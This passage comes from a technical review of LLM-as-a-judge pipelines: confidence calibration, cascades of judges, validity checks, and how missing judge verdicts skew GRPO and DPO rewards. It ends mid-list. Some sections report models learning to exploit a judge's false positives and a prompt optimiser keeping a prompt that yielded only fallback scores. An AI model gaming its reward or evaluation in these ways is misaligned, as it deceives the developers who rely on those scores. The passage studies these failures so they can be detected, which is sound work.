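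Escalating means passing the item to a stronger judge or a person. Raising λ usually lowers the error rate among accepted verdicts, but it also lowers coverage. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to a 1970 paper in which C. K. Chow derived the best rule for trading errors against rejections. Suppose a wrong verdict carries a loss of w, and escalation carries a loss of e and always produces the right verdict. Accepting an item then carries an average loss of (1 − c)w, so the pipeline should accept when c is at least 1 − e/w. If the loss from a wrong verdict is ten times the loss from a human check, the threshold is 0.9.

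This calculation works only if verdicts with a confidence of 0.9 are right 90% of the time. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, found that judges are usually overconfident and developed a method that sets the threshold from human labels instead.

### Estimating confidence

A judge's confidence score can be the probability it assigns to its chosen label or a number it states when asked. Jung and colleagues tested both on pairs of chatbot answers, counting a verdict as right if it matched the preference of most human annotators. GPT-4-turbo was right on 72.4% of the pairs, but its confidence differed from its accuracy by about 22 percentage points on average with either method.

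Their alternative, simulated annotators, runs the judge five times on each pair. Each prompt contains five example comparisons with one human annotator's preferences, and the judge predicts that annotator's choice on the new pair. The pipeline averages the five probabilities for each label, then takes the label with the higher average as the verdict and that average as the confidence. If the five runs give A probabilities of 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.60 and 0.30, the verdict is A with a confidence of 0.72.

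The table shows the results for GPT-4-turbo. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. AUROC here measures how well confidence ranks right verdicts above wrong ones, and a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Confidence measure | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the chosen label | 0.217 | 0.642 |
| Number stated by the judge | 0.215 | 0.550 |
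| Five prompts whose examples have random preferences | 0.113 | 0.705 |
| Five simulated annotators | 0.095 | 0.723 |

Most of the improvement over the label probability remains when the preferences in the examples are random. It therefore seems to come mainly from averaging over several prompts, and less from imitating particular people.

### From human labels to a guarantee

The method works with any reasonable confidence measure, though a poor one leads to more abstentions. The user chooses a tolerated disagreement rate α and an error level δ. The method then looks for a threshold λ for which

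P(verdict matches the human label, given c(x) ≥ λ) ≥ 1 − α

holds with probability at least 1 − δ. The second probability is there because the calibration set, a sample of items with human labels, could be unusually easy by chance. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the judge on the calibration set, which contained 500 pairs in the main experiments.
2. Start with a very high threshold, such as 0.999, and count the accepted items n and the disagreements with human labels k.
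3. Find the highest true disagreement rate R at which k or fewer disagreements would still have a probability of at least δ: R⁺ = sup{R : P(Bin(n, R) ≤ k) ≥ δ}.
4. If R⁺ is at most α, lower the threshold and repeat. Otherwise, stop and keep the last threshold that passed.

Suppose α is 10% and a threshold of 0.95 accepts 100 calibration items, with 5 disagreements. If the true disagreement rate were 9.1%, a sample of 100 would still have 5 or fewer disagreements one time in ten. The upper bound is therefore 9.1% with δ = 0.1, so the threshold passes, but 10.2% with δ = 0.05, so it fails.

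With δ still at 0.1, suppose a threshold of 0.90 accepts 150 items with 12 disagreements. The observed rate of 8% is below the 10% target, but the upper bound is 11.6%, so the pipeline keeps the threshold at 0.95. A sample with fewer than 22 accepted items can't pass, because the bound stays above 10% even with no disagreements.

Testing many thresholds normally increases the chance that a bad one, whose true rate is too high, passes by luck. This procedure avoids that problem by testing thresholds in an order fixed in advance and stopping at the first failure. It can select a bad threshold only if the first bad one in the sequence passes, which happens with probability at most δ.

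Jung and colleagues compared their method with simpler ones on summaries of Reddit posts. The target was 90% agreement, with δ = 0.1, and they repeated the experiment on 1,000 random splits of the data:

| How the threshold was chosen | Coverage | Runs that met the target |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo, confidence of at least 0.9 taken at face value | 89.6% | 42.0% |
| GPT-4-turbo, observed disagreement below 10% | 57.7% | 47.5% |
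| Upper bound, with a cascade of three judges | 55.7% | 90.8% |

The judges also differ in the last row, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the bound. Still, choosing a threshold by the observed rate alone missed the target about half the time, as expected from a rule with no margin for chance.

### Escalating to a stronger judge

In a cascade, the cheapest judge evaluates every item and sends the ones it is unsure about to the next judge. Jung and colleagues used Mistral-7B, then GPT-3.5-turbo, then GPT-4-turbo, and calibrated each judge on the items that earlier judges had passed on to it. To keep the total chance of failure within δ, they divided δ by the number of judges, which makes each test stricter. With δ = 0.1 split three ways, the upper bound on the disagreement rate after 5 disagreements in 100 items rises from 9.1% to about 10.9%, which would fail a 10% limit.

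On Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two chatbots' answers, GPT-4-turbo alone agreed with the votes 77.8% of the time. With a target of 85% agreement, the cascade accepted verdicts on 63.2% of the pairs and met the target in 91.0% of runs. GPT-4-turbo supplied only 17.5% of the accepted verdicts.

However, that version ran five simulated annotators per judge, which cost 2.8 times as much as asking GPT-4-turbo once about every pair. A version with one run per judge cost 34% less than GPT-4-turbo alone and still covered 60.9% of the pairs, so the extra runs added little coverage here.

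The second stage can also be the same judge with more information. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026), a judge decides whether answers to factual questions are correct. If the judge is unsure, the pipeline searches the web and asks again with the results in the prompt. If the judge is still unsure, the pipeline abstains. With a 20% limit on errors, Qwen3-14B settled about 45% of the answers to TriviaQA questions without a search.

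Badshah and colleagues search all pairs of thresholds for the one with the highest coverage. Their proof only covers a pair fixed in advance, and a search over many pairs tends to pick one that did well by luck. They therefore also report a stricter version that divides δ by the number of pairs. With 500 distinct scores in each stage, there are 250,000 pairs, so a δ of 0.05 becomes 0.0000002. Jung and colleagues avoid this reduction by testing thresholds in a fixed order.

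### JEV-as-a-Judge and its validity rules

A cascade also needs a rule for first-stage outputs that are not verdicts. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) sets out such rules in unusual detail. JEV is a commercial service that returns a label and a probability for every allowed label, but no text. Each judgment costs about 1/277 as much as one from GPT-6 Astra, the stronger judge in the paper's main cascade.

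Li and colleagues accept an output as valid only if it meets all of these conditions:

- it contains every required field
- its label is one of those allowed
- its probabilities are finite and sum to 1, within 0.025
- its verdict is the most probable label

Invalid outputs are never repaired or rerun to get a better answer, although up to three attempts are allowed after a connection failure. They count as errors in measurements of accuracy. In the cascade, an invalid output from JEV always goes to GPT-6, and an invalid output from GPT-6 counts as an error.

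These rules had little effect on the main cascade, because JEV's output was valid on all 5,172 base items and GPT-6's on all but one. They matter more for Qwen3.6 27B, which failed on 174 items, partly because of rate limits and other service failures. On JudgeBench, it scored 72.3% with failures counted as errors and 87.5% on its valid outputs alone. The first figure measures the service as a user would experience it, and the second measures the model's judgment on the items it completed.

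For pairs of answers, JEV judges both orders and the pipeline averages its probabilities:

p̄(A) = ½ [p(A) with A shown first + p(A) with B shown first]

The pipeline accepts the more probable answer if its average is at least 0.9. Li and colleagues chose this threshold on 96 labelled pairs, then applied it unchanged to 1,610 others:

| Pairs | JEV alone | Cascade | GPT-6 alone | Escalated | Fee relative to GPT-6 |
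|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench (1,340) | 92.8% | 93.7% | 92.4% | 24.8% | 26.7% |
| JudgeBench (270) | 81.3% | 92.2% | 93.0% | 64.8% | 66.8% |
| All (1,610) | 90.9% | 93.4% | 92.5% | 31.5% | 41.4% |

The cascade was 0.9 points more accurate than GPT-6 alone, which is possible because the two judges make different mistakes. The escalated pairs contained 85% of JEV's errors. But the overall figures mostly reflect RewardBench, whose pairs cover chat, safety and reasoning. On the harder technical questions in JudgeBench, the cascade escalated most of the pairs and saved only a third of the fee.

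A threshold chosen on few labels can fail badly on one kind of task. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the stronger judge, the same selection rule gave a threshold of 0.7, and the cascade was 4.8 points less accurate on JudgeBench than GPT-5.6 Sol alone. Only 32 of the 96 pairs used to select the threshold came from JudgeBench, and the rule used only the observed loss of accuracy on the 96 pairs. In simulations with about 100 labels and GPT-6 as the stronger judge, a rule based on a confidence bound cut the risk of losing more than two points of accuracy from about 45% to about 5%.

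Li and colleagues then tested the safer rule on 570 pairs from two new sets of tasks, using 100 labels to set each threshold. JEV alone scored only 76.1%, so the cascade escalated 74% of the pairs to GPT-6. The cascade matched GPT-6's score of 90.2% at 75.5% of the cost.

JEV's confidence was less reliable when the worse answer was written more elaborately. On RM-Bench, which varies the style of the answers, the AUROC of its confidence was 0.84 when both answers had the same style and 0.76 when the worse one was more elaborate. Among verdicts with a confidence of at least 0.9, the error rate rose from 3.0% to 7.9%. A threshold strict enough to escalate these errors would also escalate many correct verdicts.

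### Signals from inside the model

A model's internal activations may contain information that is missing from its output probabilities. Gulati and Wunder tested this with three open models that solved mathematics problems and then judged their own answers with YES or NO. They measured how well the activations and the probabilities each identified wrong answers, not wrong verdicts, so the study is only indirect evidence about judging errors.

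For each judgment, the researchers recorded the activations of the model's attention heads just before the verdict. Attention heads are the components that combine information from different parts of the text. The researchers selected the 32 heads that best separated right from wrong answers in the training data and trained a small neural network, called a probe, on those heads' activations. To compare the probe's score with the renormalised probability of YES, they flagged the 5% of answers that scored lowest on each measure.

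The table shows what share of all wrong answers each method flagged. The last column shows the highest share that any method could flag within the 5% limit, calculated from the published error counts.

| Model and dataset | Probe | Probability of YES | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, GSM8K | 48.7% | 26.3% | 82.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K | 40.2% | 30.8% | 61.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 22.7% | 12.0% | 27.9% |
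| Gemma 3 12B, MATH | 25.4% | 20.0% | 27.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH | 17.0% | 15.7% | 18.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH | 10.1% | 8.0% | 10.1% |

The probe did better in all six tests. Its low figure for Llama on MATH is close to the best possible. Almost half of the answers were wrong, so flagging 5% of all answers could catch only about a tenth of the errors, and virtually every answer the probe flagged was wrong. With higher limits, the probe stayed ahead on MATH for all three models. On GSM8K, its advantage grew for Llama but shrank towards zero for Gemma and Qwen. For Qwen on GSM8K, the two signals also had similar AUROCs over all thresholds (0.858 for the probe and 0.873 for YES).

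Training the probe requires thousands of labelled answers and access to the model's weights, and the probe doesn't transfer well between datasets. When Gulati and Wunder trained it on one dataset and tested it on the other, its AUROC was 0.04 to 0.27 lower than that of a probe trained on the test dataset's own data, and the plain probability of YES did better than the transferred probe in five of six cases. The numerical precision of the weights and the limit on answer length also differed between the datasets, so the cause of the drop is unclear.

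The probe may also have learned to detect the model's confidence in its answer rather than whether the answer is correct. Using a probe to find invalid judgments would require examples labelled by whether the judge had assessed the answer, which this study did not include.

### Confident verdicts without a judgment

High confidence doesn't show that the judge had any basis for its verdict. Li and colleagues asked JEV, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5.4 whether each of 200 chatbot responses contained invented facts, without supplying any reference material. Human annotators had marked half of the responses as containing invented facts. The judges agreed with the annotators on only 53.5% to 56.0% of the responses, but their average confidence was between 0.91 and 0.96. JEV's confidence had an AUROC of 0.498, so no threshold would have separated its right verdicts from its wrong ones. The judges' confidence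 doesn't show whether they weighed the claims and got them wrong or guessed.

A judge can be confident in a verdict that depends on answer order. Across 1,850 pairs, JEV changed its verdict on 95 when the answers were swapped, but only 3 of those verdicts had a confidence of at least 0.9 in the original order. For Qwen3.5 27B, 131 of 187 changed verdicts were that confident, and for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 40 of 77. A 0.9 threshold applied only to the original order would accept most of Qwen's position-dependent verdicts. Averaging the probabilities from both orders helps because contradictory verdicts pull the average toward 0.5. If a judge gives answer A a probability of 0.95 when it comes first and 0.05 when it comes second, the average is 0.5 and the pair goes to the stronger judge.

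Renormalised probabilities can suggest high confidence even when the verdict-token mass is tiny and the judge was about to write something else. The validity rules in *JEV-as-a-Judge* would not catch this, because dividing probabilities by their total always makes them sum to 1.

### What the guarantee leaves open

A guarantee of 90% agreement is an average over all accepted items, so it can hold even if some of the verdicts are invalid. For example, suppose a judge accepts 1,000 comparisons, assesses 900 of them, and agrees with people on 855. On the other 100, it picks the first answer without assessing either, and matches the human label on 50 by luck. Total agreement is 90.5%, which meets the target even though the judge didn't assess a tenth of the comparisons. If those 100 are all the comparisons on one topic, the results for that topic are no better than chance.

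The guarantee also assumes that new items resemble the calibration set. Jung and colleagues tested a mild violation by calibrating on answers from some chatbots and evaluating answers from others, though all the conversations came from the same platform. The cascade still met its targets in more than 90% of runs, but coverage at the 85% target fell from 63.2% to 55.4%.

Larger changes require new thresholds. To stay within half a point of GPT-6's accuracy, the JEV cascade needed no escalation on RewardBench, but it needed a threshold of 0.8 on HaluEval (a benchmark of factual accuracy) and 0.99 on JudgeBench. Changing the judge's prompt, weights or serving software can also invalidate a threshold, so these changes call for recalibration too.

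Abstention also changes which items remain. Jung and colleagues collected three to five human votes per pair on a sample from Chatbot Arena. On average, 90.2% of the voters agreed with the majority on pairs that the cascade accepted, compared with 81.5% on pairs it declined. The accepted pairs are therefore easier, and a high agreement rate on them is weak evidence about the rest. A comparison of two chatbots that uses only accepted pairs would leave out many of the pairs on which they are most closely matched, and, as with refusals, the missing verdicts can bias the result.

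### Validity before confidence

The voting data also show why a pipeline should not treat low confidence as a sign of an invalid judgment. A judge that gives A a probability of 0.55 on a pair that divides human voters may have assessed both answers well and found them close. A refusal or an unfinished reply, however, has no meaningful confidence. If the pipeline records a confidence of zero for every failed call, a judge that often crashes will look like one that abstains appropriately.

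*Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) compares abstention methods only on items where every method produced a valid output, to avoid artificial confidence scores that could distort the comparison. This isolates the quality of the confidence scores but may leave out difficult items. Li and colleagues count failures as errors, which is better for deciding whether to use a particular pipeline. Reporting the number of failures separately makes either result easier to interpret.

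A pipeline should check for refusals and format errors, measure the verdict-token mass before renormalising, and run the swap check on pairs. Only verdicts that pass should go on to the confidence threshold. The calibration items must go through the same checks. The binomial bound then still applies, because the checks and the threshold together are a stricter rule for accepting items. The developer has to choose the checks before looking at the calibration labels, since choosing them to improve the agreement rate would bring back the problem of testing many rules and keeping a lucky one.

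Items that fail a validity check may also need to be routed differently from low-confidence items. A stronger judge is sensible for a close pair but may not help with a refusal. On the COVID-19 passages described earlier, Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused a quarter of the calls and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 refused none. A cascade from Haiku to Sonnet would have sent some uncertain items to a judge that would not grade them. The log should therefore count low-confidence verdicts and invalid outputs separately, because a rise in a combined count could mean either that the items have become harder or that the judge has stopped working.

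## What undetected invalid judgments do to reward data

A training loop needs a reward for every response it learns from. If the judge refuses or its reply doesn't parse, the pipeline has to make up a reward or leave the response out, and either choice can change what the model learns.

### One lost verdict in a group of eight

Suppose GRPO samples eight equally good responses to a prompt. The judge scores seven of them 0.8. It would have scored the eighth 0.8 too, but its reply does not parse and the pipeline records 0. The group's mean is 0.7 and its standard deviation is about 0.265, so the advantages are:

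- each of the seven: (0.8 − 0.7) / 0.265 ≈ +0.38
- the eighth: (0 − 0.7) / 0.265 ≈ −2.65

If the judge's reply had parsed, all eight scores would have been equal and this prompt would have produced no update. Instead, training makes the eighth response much less likely, although it is as good as the others. Dropping that response would leave seven equal scores and no update, which is the right outcome here.

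Recording a milder score would not help when GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation. If all the other scores in a group of G are equal, a single lower score gets an advantage of −√(G − 1), however small the gap. A fallback value of 0.5 would therefore also give the eighth response −2.65 (or −2.47 in code that uses the sample standard deviation). In the variant of GRPO that skips this division, the fallback value does matter, and the advantage is −0.7 for a fallback of 0 and about −0.26 for 0.5.

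Most groups contain some real differences, which a fallback score can outweigh. In the next example, two of the eight responses have a true score of 0.9, four have 0.8 and two have 0.7. The pipeline loses the verdict on one of the 0.8 responses.

| Response | No failure | Failure recorded as 0 | Failure recorded as 0.5 | Failure dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scored 0.9 | +1.41 | +0.73 | +1.13 | +1.32 |
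| Scored 0.8 | 0 | +0.37 | +0.31 | 0 |
| Scored 0.7 | −1.41 | 0 | −0.51 | −1.32 |
| Verdict lost | 0 | −2.56 | −2.15 | – |

With a fallback of 0, training no longer discourages the two worst responses, and it encourages average ones. Even if only 2% of judge calls fail at random, about 15% of groups of eight contain at least one failure.

### What to record when there is no verdict

#### Zero

Zero is a popular score for invalid judgments because a model can't earn points by making the judge fail. In *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B on questions about scientific documents and gave invalid judge output what they call a "conservative zero reward". They used groups of 32 and compared each score with the mean of the other 31. If the judge failed on one response and gave the other 31 equal scores, the failed one would get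 an advantage of about −5.7 under that rule, so zero is conservative only in that it never scores a response too high.

A zero recorded for a parse failure also looks like a real score. Bhattarai and colleagues report that zero rewards became steadily rarer during training, but they do not separate parse failures from answers that earned no points. The answers could have improved, the model could have stopped writing answers that made the judge fail, or both.

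When a rubric includes penalties, scoring a missing verdict as zero can even raise the reward, just as counting an abstention as "not met" can spare a response a deduction. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) scores each criterion from 0 to 1, multiplies the score by the criterion's weight and adds up the results. On some of its benchmarks, a missing score becomes 0 unless the user turns on a strict mode that stops the run for debugging. Suppose a legal answer earns full marks on two criteria, worth 5 and 3 points, and should lose 4 points for misquoting a statute. Its reward should be (5 + 3 − 4)/8 = 0.5, but if the verdict on the misquotation is missing, the reward is 1. A rule that never gives too high a reward would have to assume that the response misquoted the statute.

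A missing score can also affect other criteria. Lv and colleagues' method reduces the credit for a criterion when the response fails another criterion on which it depends. With their default settings, a failed strong prerequisite leaves 20% of the dependent criterion's credit, and a failed activation condition leaves none. A missing score recorded as 0 has the same effect as a real failure. One call to their judge covers up to four criteria, so a single malformed reply could remove several scores.

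#### A configurable default

OpenEnv, an open-source library of training environments, leaves the fallback value to the user. Meta's code for its LLM judge returns a default score when it finds no number in the reply. The default is 0 unless the user changes it, and the code returns it as an ordinary number with no flag. The standard parser takes the first number anywhere in the reply and limits it to the range from 0 to 1. It would read these invented replies as follows:

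| Judge's reply | Intended score | Recorded reward |
|---|---|---|
| "I can't rate this." | None | 0 |
| "Score (0-1): 0.3" | 0.3 | 0 |
| "8/10" | 0.8 | 1 |
| "The code has 2 bugs. Score: 0.3" | 0.3 | 1 |

OpenEnv's own tutorial, *Rubrics*, contains a mistake of this kind. An example judge rates the clarity of an explanation from 0 to 10, but the code still limits the result to between 0 and 1, so every rating from 1 to 10 becomes 1. In a group where all the real ratings are at least 1, only parse failures would create differences in reward, and the model would learn only from those.

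In this library, a failed judgment can also cancel the reward from other checks. If a user runs several checks in sequence, the first zero ends the sequence and makes the total zero. A response could pass its tests and still get no reward because the judge's reply contained no number.

The code returns the default before it applies the limits, so a user can set the default to −1 to mark failures. The training code must then remove the responses marked −1 before it computes advantages. If the judge is one of several weighted components, the −1 can't be identified from the total, but OpenEnv stores each component's latest score, so the training code can check the judge's score instead.

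#### The midpoint

Giving a missing verdict the middle score looks neutral, but GRPO compares it with the rest of the group:

| Fallback value | Failed response when the other seven score 0.8 | Failed response when the other seven score 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.65 | −2.65 |
| 0.5 | −2.65 | +2.65 |
| None (dropped) | No update | No update |

On a hard prompt where every real attempt scores badly, a response whose judgment failed gets the highest score in the group if it is assigned the midpoint. Assigning it the mean of the group's valid scores avoids this, because its advantage is then zero.

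#### Dropping the response

Dropping a response means the comparison uses only valid scores, so it is the safest default for rare, random failures. But the model then learns nothing from the dropped responses, including any that deserved a low score. For example, if the judge refuses to score responses that contain dangerous instructions and the pipeline drops those responses, training never directly discourages the model from writing them.

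#### Retrying

If each call fails independently 5% of the time, three attempts will all fail for about one item in 8,000. Retrying works well for network errors but may help little when the judge refuses the topic or runs at temperature zero.

Retrying can also favour one verdict. Suppose a judge would approve a response in 60% of runs and object in 40%, but half of its objections are long enough to hit the token limit. If the pipeline retries until a reply parses, it records approval 60/(60 + 20) = 75% of the time. Dropping the failures would produce the same bias. A developer can check for this bias by rerunning a sample of failed items with a much higher token limit and comparing the verdicts with those on other items.

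Sometimes the item being judged needs to be produced again. The *BlueLM-GUI Technical Report* (2026) describes an agent that the phone maker vivo trained to operate apps on real phones. If an expired login or a network error breaks an evaluation run, vivo resets the phone and repeats the run, because a score from the broken run would not measure the agent's performance.

#### Escalating

The evaluation used by vivo requires several judges to agree that a run succeeded. If they disagree, an expert decides, and vivo uses the expert's verdict to clarify the judging rules. This is practical for a benchmark of 150 tasks, but people can't review every failure when training produces thousands of responses an hour.

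Escalation can also mix two reward scales in one group. In *Jev-as-a-Reward*, Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) trained models on the safety probabilities returned by JEV, the commercial judge described earlier. In one version, they sent every response with JEV confidence below 0.93 to GPT-4o mini, whose verdict became a reward of 0 or 1. A response with a safety probability of 0.94 kept that number as its reward, while one with lower confidence could get 1. GRPO would then favour the second response. Sending the whole group to the second judge would avoid the mismatch but cost more.

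### When the fallback score wins

An optimiser can even select for invalid judgments. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, Wahi (2026) used one language model to rate codebases from 1 to 5 and a second to repeatedly rewrite the first one's prompt to improve it. The system kept the prompt that produced ratings closest to those of experts.

In one round, the rewritten prompt replaced the entire scoring rubric with a placeholder. The judge had nothing to grade against and wrote prose without any ratings, so the software recorded a 3 for every quality. The system kept the new prompt after the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 points. The error fell because a constant 3 was closer to the experts' average than the original judge's scattered 4s and 5s.

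Counting parse failures or measuring the entropy of the scores would have caught this, because the count would have been at its maximum and the entropy would have been zero. Wahi's later system requires every change to pass mechanical checks, and a language model's approval can't override a failed check. The original system changed only a prompt and didn't train a model, but reinforcement learning also favours whatever raises the recorded score.

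The fallback rule can also matter more than the differences between models. *Same Outputs, Different Scores* (Hasan and Lwowski, 2026) examines the official scoring code of eight multiple-choice benchmarks for models that read images. These graders are text-matching rules, not LLM judges, but they also need a fallback for replies that name no clear option. Three choose the option whose spelling is closest to the reply, two pick an option at random, one assumes "yes", one first asks a language model to extract the answer, and only one marks the reply wrong.

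Hasan and Lwowski ran five open models on MMAD, a benchmark of industrial inspection, and scored the same stored replies under different rules. Three of the models gave clean letters, so the choice of rule made no difference to them. The other two often did not:

| Model | Replies without a clear letter | Accuracy, closest option | Accuracy, counted as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixtral-12B | 29% | 65.6% | 44.4% |
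| Llama-3.2-11B | 37% | 74.1% | 52.2% |

The official rule picks the option whose spelling is closest to the reply. When asked whether a part was defective, one model replied "The object is a nail", which the grader marked correct because the closest option was "Yes". People labelled 110 replies that had no clear option letter. Only 23% committed to an option, but the official rule marked 72% as correct. Marking all of them wrong was also inaccurate, since 17% stated the correct answer in words.

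If a developer used the official rule as a training reward, a model could earn most of the available points on such items without answering. Fewer options make the problem worse, because a random choice is right a quarter of the time with four options but half the time with two, as in a yes-or-no reward. Hasan and Lwowski recommend publishing the share of unclear replies and the results under at least two scoring rules. Making the same comparison on stored judge replies would show how much the rewards depend on the fallback.

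### Preference pairs

Training on preference pairs has no group mean for a bad score to shift, but invalid labels still dilute the data. Let u be the share of labels that are uninformative, because the judge did not assess the pair, and let a be the accuracy of the others. If the order of the two responses is random, an uninformative label is right half the time:

label accuracy = (1 − u)a + u/2

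With a = 85% and u = 20%, accuracy is 78%. Comparing the labels with human preferences would show that the judge is mediocre, but not that a fifth of its labels are noise.

If a fraction u of the labels are random, with A and B equally likely, the response preferred on average stays the same. When a valid verdict is for A with probability p, a recorded label is for A with probability (1 − u)p + u/2, which is above one half whenever p is. The margin over one half shrinks by a factor of 1 − u, so measuring a fairly weak preference with the same precision takes about 1/(1 − u)² times as many pairs, or 56% more when u = 20%.

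The result is different if the order is not random. Suppose the judge picks the first response whenever it fails to assess a pair, as nearly all the flipped forced reads did in the study by Villuri and colleagues. If the better response comes first in a share s of those pairs, then

label accuracy = (1 − u)a + us

Invalid labels can bias the data towards one model in a way that accuracy alone doesn't show. Suppose a pipeline compares two equally good models on 1,000 pairs and always puts the new model first. Each model writes the better response half the time, so s is one half and accuracy is still 78%. The 800 valid labels split evenly, but all 200 invalid labels go to the first response, so the new model wins 600 to 400. DPO would then train a model to imitate whatever distinguishes the new model's responses, such as a longer introduction. Randomising the order makes these errors cancel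 out on average, while running both orders and discarding contradictory verdicts removes them.

Pairing the best-scored response with the worst, as the developers of LLM-jp-4 did, concentrates judge failures in the rejected examples. If such a pipeline recorded failures as 0, a response the judge failed to score would nearly always be the worst, and the score gap would always be large enough to pass their filter. With eight responses per prompt and a 2% failure rate, about 15% of the rejected examples would be responses that the judge never scored.

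### Random failures and failures with a pattern

Whether a failure teaches the model something false depends on what it correlates with. Take two kinds of response with the same true score r, whose verdicts fail at rates f₁ and f₂. If m is the fallback value, the average recorded reward of the first kind is r + f₁(m − r). The difference between the two kinds is

(f₁ − f₂)(m − r)

If failures are random, f₁ equals f₂ and the difference is zero. Individual updates are still wrong, but they don't consistently favour either kind. If the judge fails on 10% of long responses and 2% of short ones, and both deserve a score of 0.8, a fallback of 0 lowers the average score of long responses by 0.064 points more than that of short ones. The true scores in the table at the start had a standard deviation of only 0.071, so this penalty is large enough to teach the model to write shorter answers.

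The sign of the effect depends on how good the responses are. With a fallback of 0.5, the long responses lose 0.024 points if both kinds deserve 0.8, but gain 0.024 if both deserve 0.2. A weak model would therefore learn to write responses that the judge can't grade, and a stronger one would learn to avoid them. With a fallback of 0, both models would learn to avoid them. Similarly, if code blocks tend to break the judge's output, the model will learn to leave them out or add more, depending on the fallback.

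Topic is different, because all the responses in a GRPO group answer the same prompt. If the judge refuses the prompt whatever the response says, every response gets the same fallback score, so there is no update and the model doesn't learn from that topic. The harm comes when the judge refuses only some of the responses. On a medical question, for example, it might grade vague answers but refuse to grade those that name a dose. Scoring those refusals as zero would teach the model to be vague, even where the dose was correct and useful. On a request for dangerous instructions, the same rule would discourage the model from complying, which happens to be the right result.

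A developer can measure these patterns without knowing the correct scores by comparing failure rates between long and short responses, responses with and without code, and responses on different topics. Comparing responses to the same prompt is best for GRPO, because only differences within a group affect the advantages. The developer should repeat the comparison during training, since the model's responses change and the judge's failure rate may change with them.

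### Filtering in the right order

Many pipelines discard groups in which all responses have the same reward, because the model learns nothing from them. The software used by Bhattarai and colleagues has an optional filter that does this and replaces the discarded groups until the batch is full, though their main run did not use it. If the pipeline has already filled in missing verdicts, the filter keeps groups it should discard. For example, it would discard a group of eight equally good responses if all had valid scores, but it keeps the group if one judgment fails and is recorded as 0.

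Suppose 60% of groups would have eight equal scores if every call succeeded, and 2% of calls fail. The failures create a false difference in about 15% of those groups, or 9% of all groups. The filter keeps these groups along with the 40% that contain real differences, so about 18% of the groups it keeps are there only because a call failed. This share rises as the model improves and more groups have equal scores. Removing invalid verdicts before applying the filter avoids this problem.

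Measures of how well a judge separates responses have the same weakness. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, use two:

- the response-level tie rate, which is the average share of response pairs within a group that have the same reward
- the group-level uniformity rate, which is the share of groups in which all rewards are equal

A lower tie rate and fewer uniform groups mean that the judge distinguishes more responses. In the first worked example, 21 of the 28 pairs are tied, so the tie rate is 75% and the group is not uniform. Without the failure, all 28 pairs would be tied and the group would be uniform. The failure makes the judge seem to distinguish more responses than it does, so these measures are meaningful only for valid verdicts.

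### Evidence from trained models

*BlueLM-GUI* measures how a more careful judge affects the finished model. The original judge looked at a whole run on the phone and could pass it if any one of several conditions held. The new judge used a list of specific conditions, each tied to a particular screenshot, and required all of them to hold. It also judged each run five times. The model trained with the original judge completed 72.52% of the benchmark's tasks, and the one trained with the new judge completed 77.42%.

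The gain is about seven tasks out of 150. The developers changed the conditions and the number of judgments together, so the result does not show how much each change contributed. *BlueLM-GUI Technical Report* attributes the gain to measuring the same objective more accurately. But requiring every condition to hold also changes which runs count as successful, while repeated judging by itself mainly removes random errors.

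More accurate judgments don't always produce a better model. Zhang and colleagues trained two small models to answer medical and scientific questions and compared True/False verdicts on each criterion with ratings from 0 to 10. Ratings produced fewer ties in all eight settings and a better test result in 10 of 16 comparisons. With gpt-oss-20b as the judge, ratings led to the better result in seven of eight comparisons, even though they matched the reference labels less often than the True/False verdicts did. Many of the differences between the trained models were small, but the results suggest that a reward's usefulness depends on how finely it separates responses as well as on its accuracy.

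By contrast, judging all the criteria in a single call increased ties in seven of eight settings and gave a better test result in only 6 of 16 comparisons. It also made the smaller judge, Qwen2.5-3B, more likely to answer True, especially for criteria in the early and middle parts of the list.

When an error raises the reward, the model can learn to cause it, as in the collapsed training run that Zhao and colleagues reported. Lyu and colleagues predicted which of a judge's false positives a model would exploit first. Their measure, exposure, is the expected number of wrongly rewarded responses of a given type in each training step:

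exposure = responses per step × how often the model writes this type × how often the judge accepts it

A response type's exposure is the expected number of responses of that type that the judge accepts per step. With 256 responses per step, a type that makes up 2% of responses and is accepted 60% of the time has an exposure of about 3. A type that the judge always accepts is harmless if the model never produces it. Lyu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B against seven judges. In 12 of the 36 main runs, the model learned to exploit the judge, and each time it started with the type that had the highest exposure. The judge's acceptance rate alone identified the type exploited first in only 6 of the 12.

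The model rarely produced such responses on its own, so Lyu and colleagues added examples to an earlier stage of its training. Without them, the model did not exploit the judge within 300 steps. The experiment is therefore good evidence about which error a model finds first, but weaker evidence about how often models exploit judges in ordinary training.

All the exploitation occurred on hard prompts. When most responses in a group fail, a wrongly accepted one gets a large positive advantage, about 2.6 times what it would get on easy prompts. A lost verdict recorded as 0 lowers a response's advantage instead, and does the most damage when the rest of the group scores well. Developers should therefore look for false positives on hard prompts and for lost verdicts on easy ones.

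None of these studies varied only the share of invalid verdicts or the fallback rule, so they don't measure how much a given failure rate harms the trained model. Lyu and colleagues cite experiments that come closer. In *An imperfect verifier is good enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye injected noise into rewards. Another of the cited experiments injected known biases into rubric judges to see how soon a model would find them. A developer could run a similar test by training twice from the same starting point, once on all the rewards and once without the invalid ones, and using a judge that played no part in training to compare the two models.

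### When the judge changes

A provider can update a judge between training runs, or during one. Lee and colleagues propose a procedure for deciding which tests to repeat. It has four stages:

1. Choose the question for the judge and a confidence threshold.
2. Test the judge on responses with human labels.
3. Train a model with the judge and measure how much harmful output the judge passes with high confidence.
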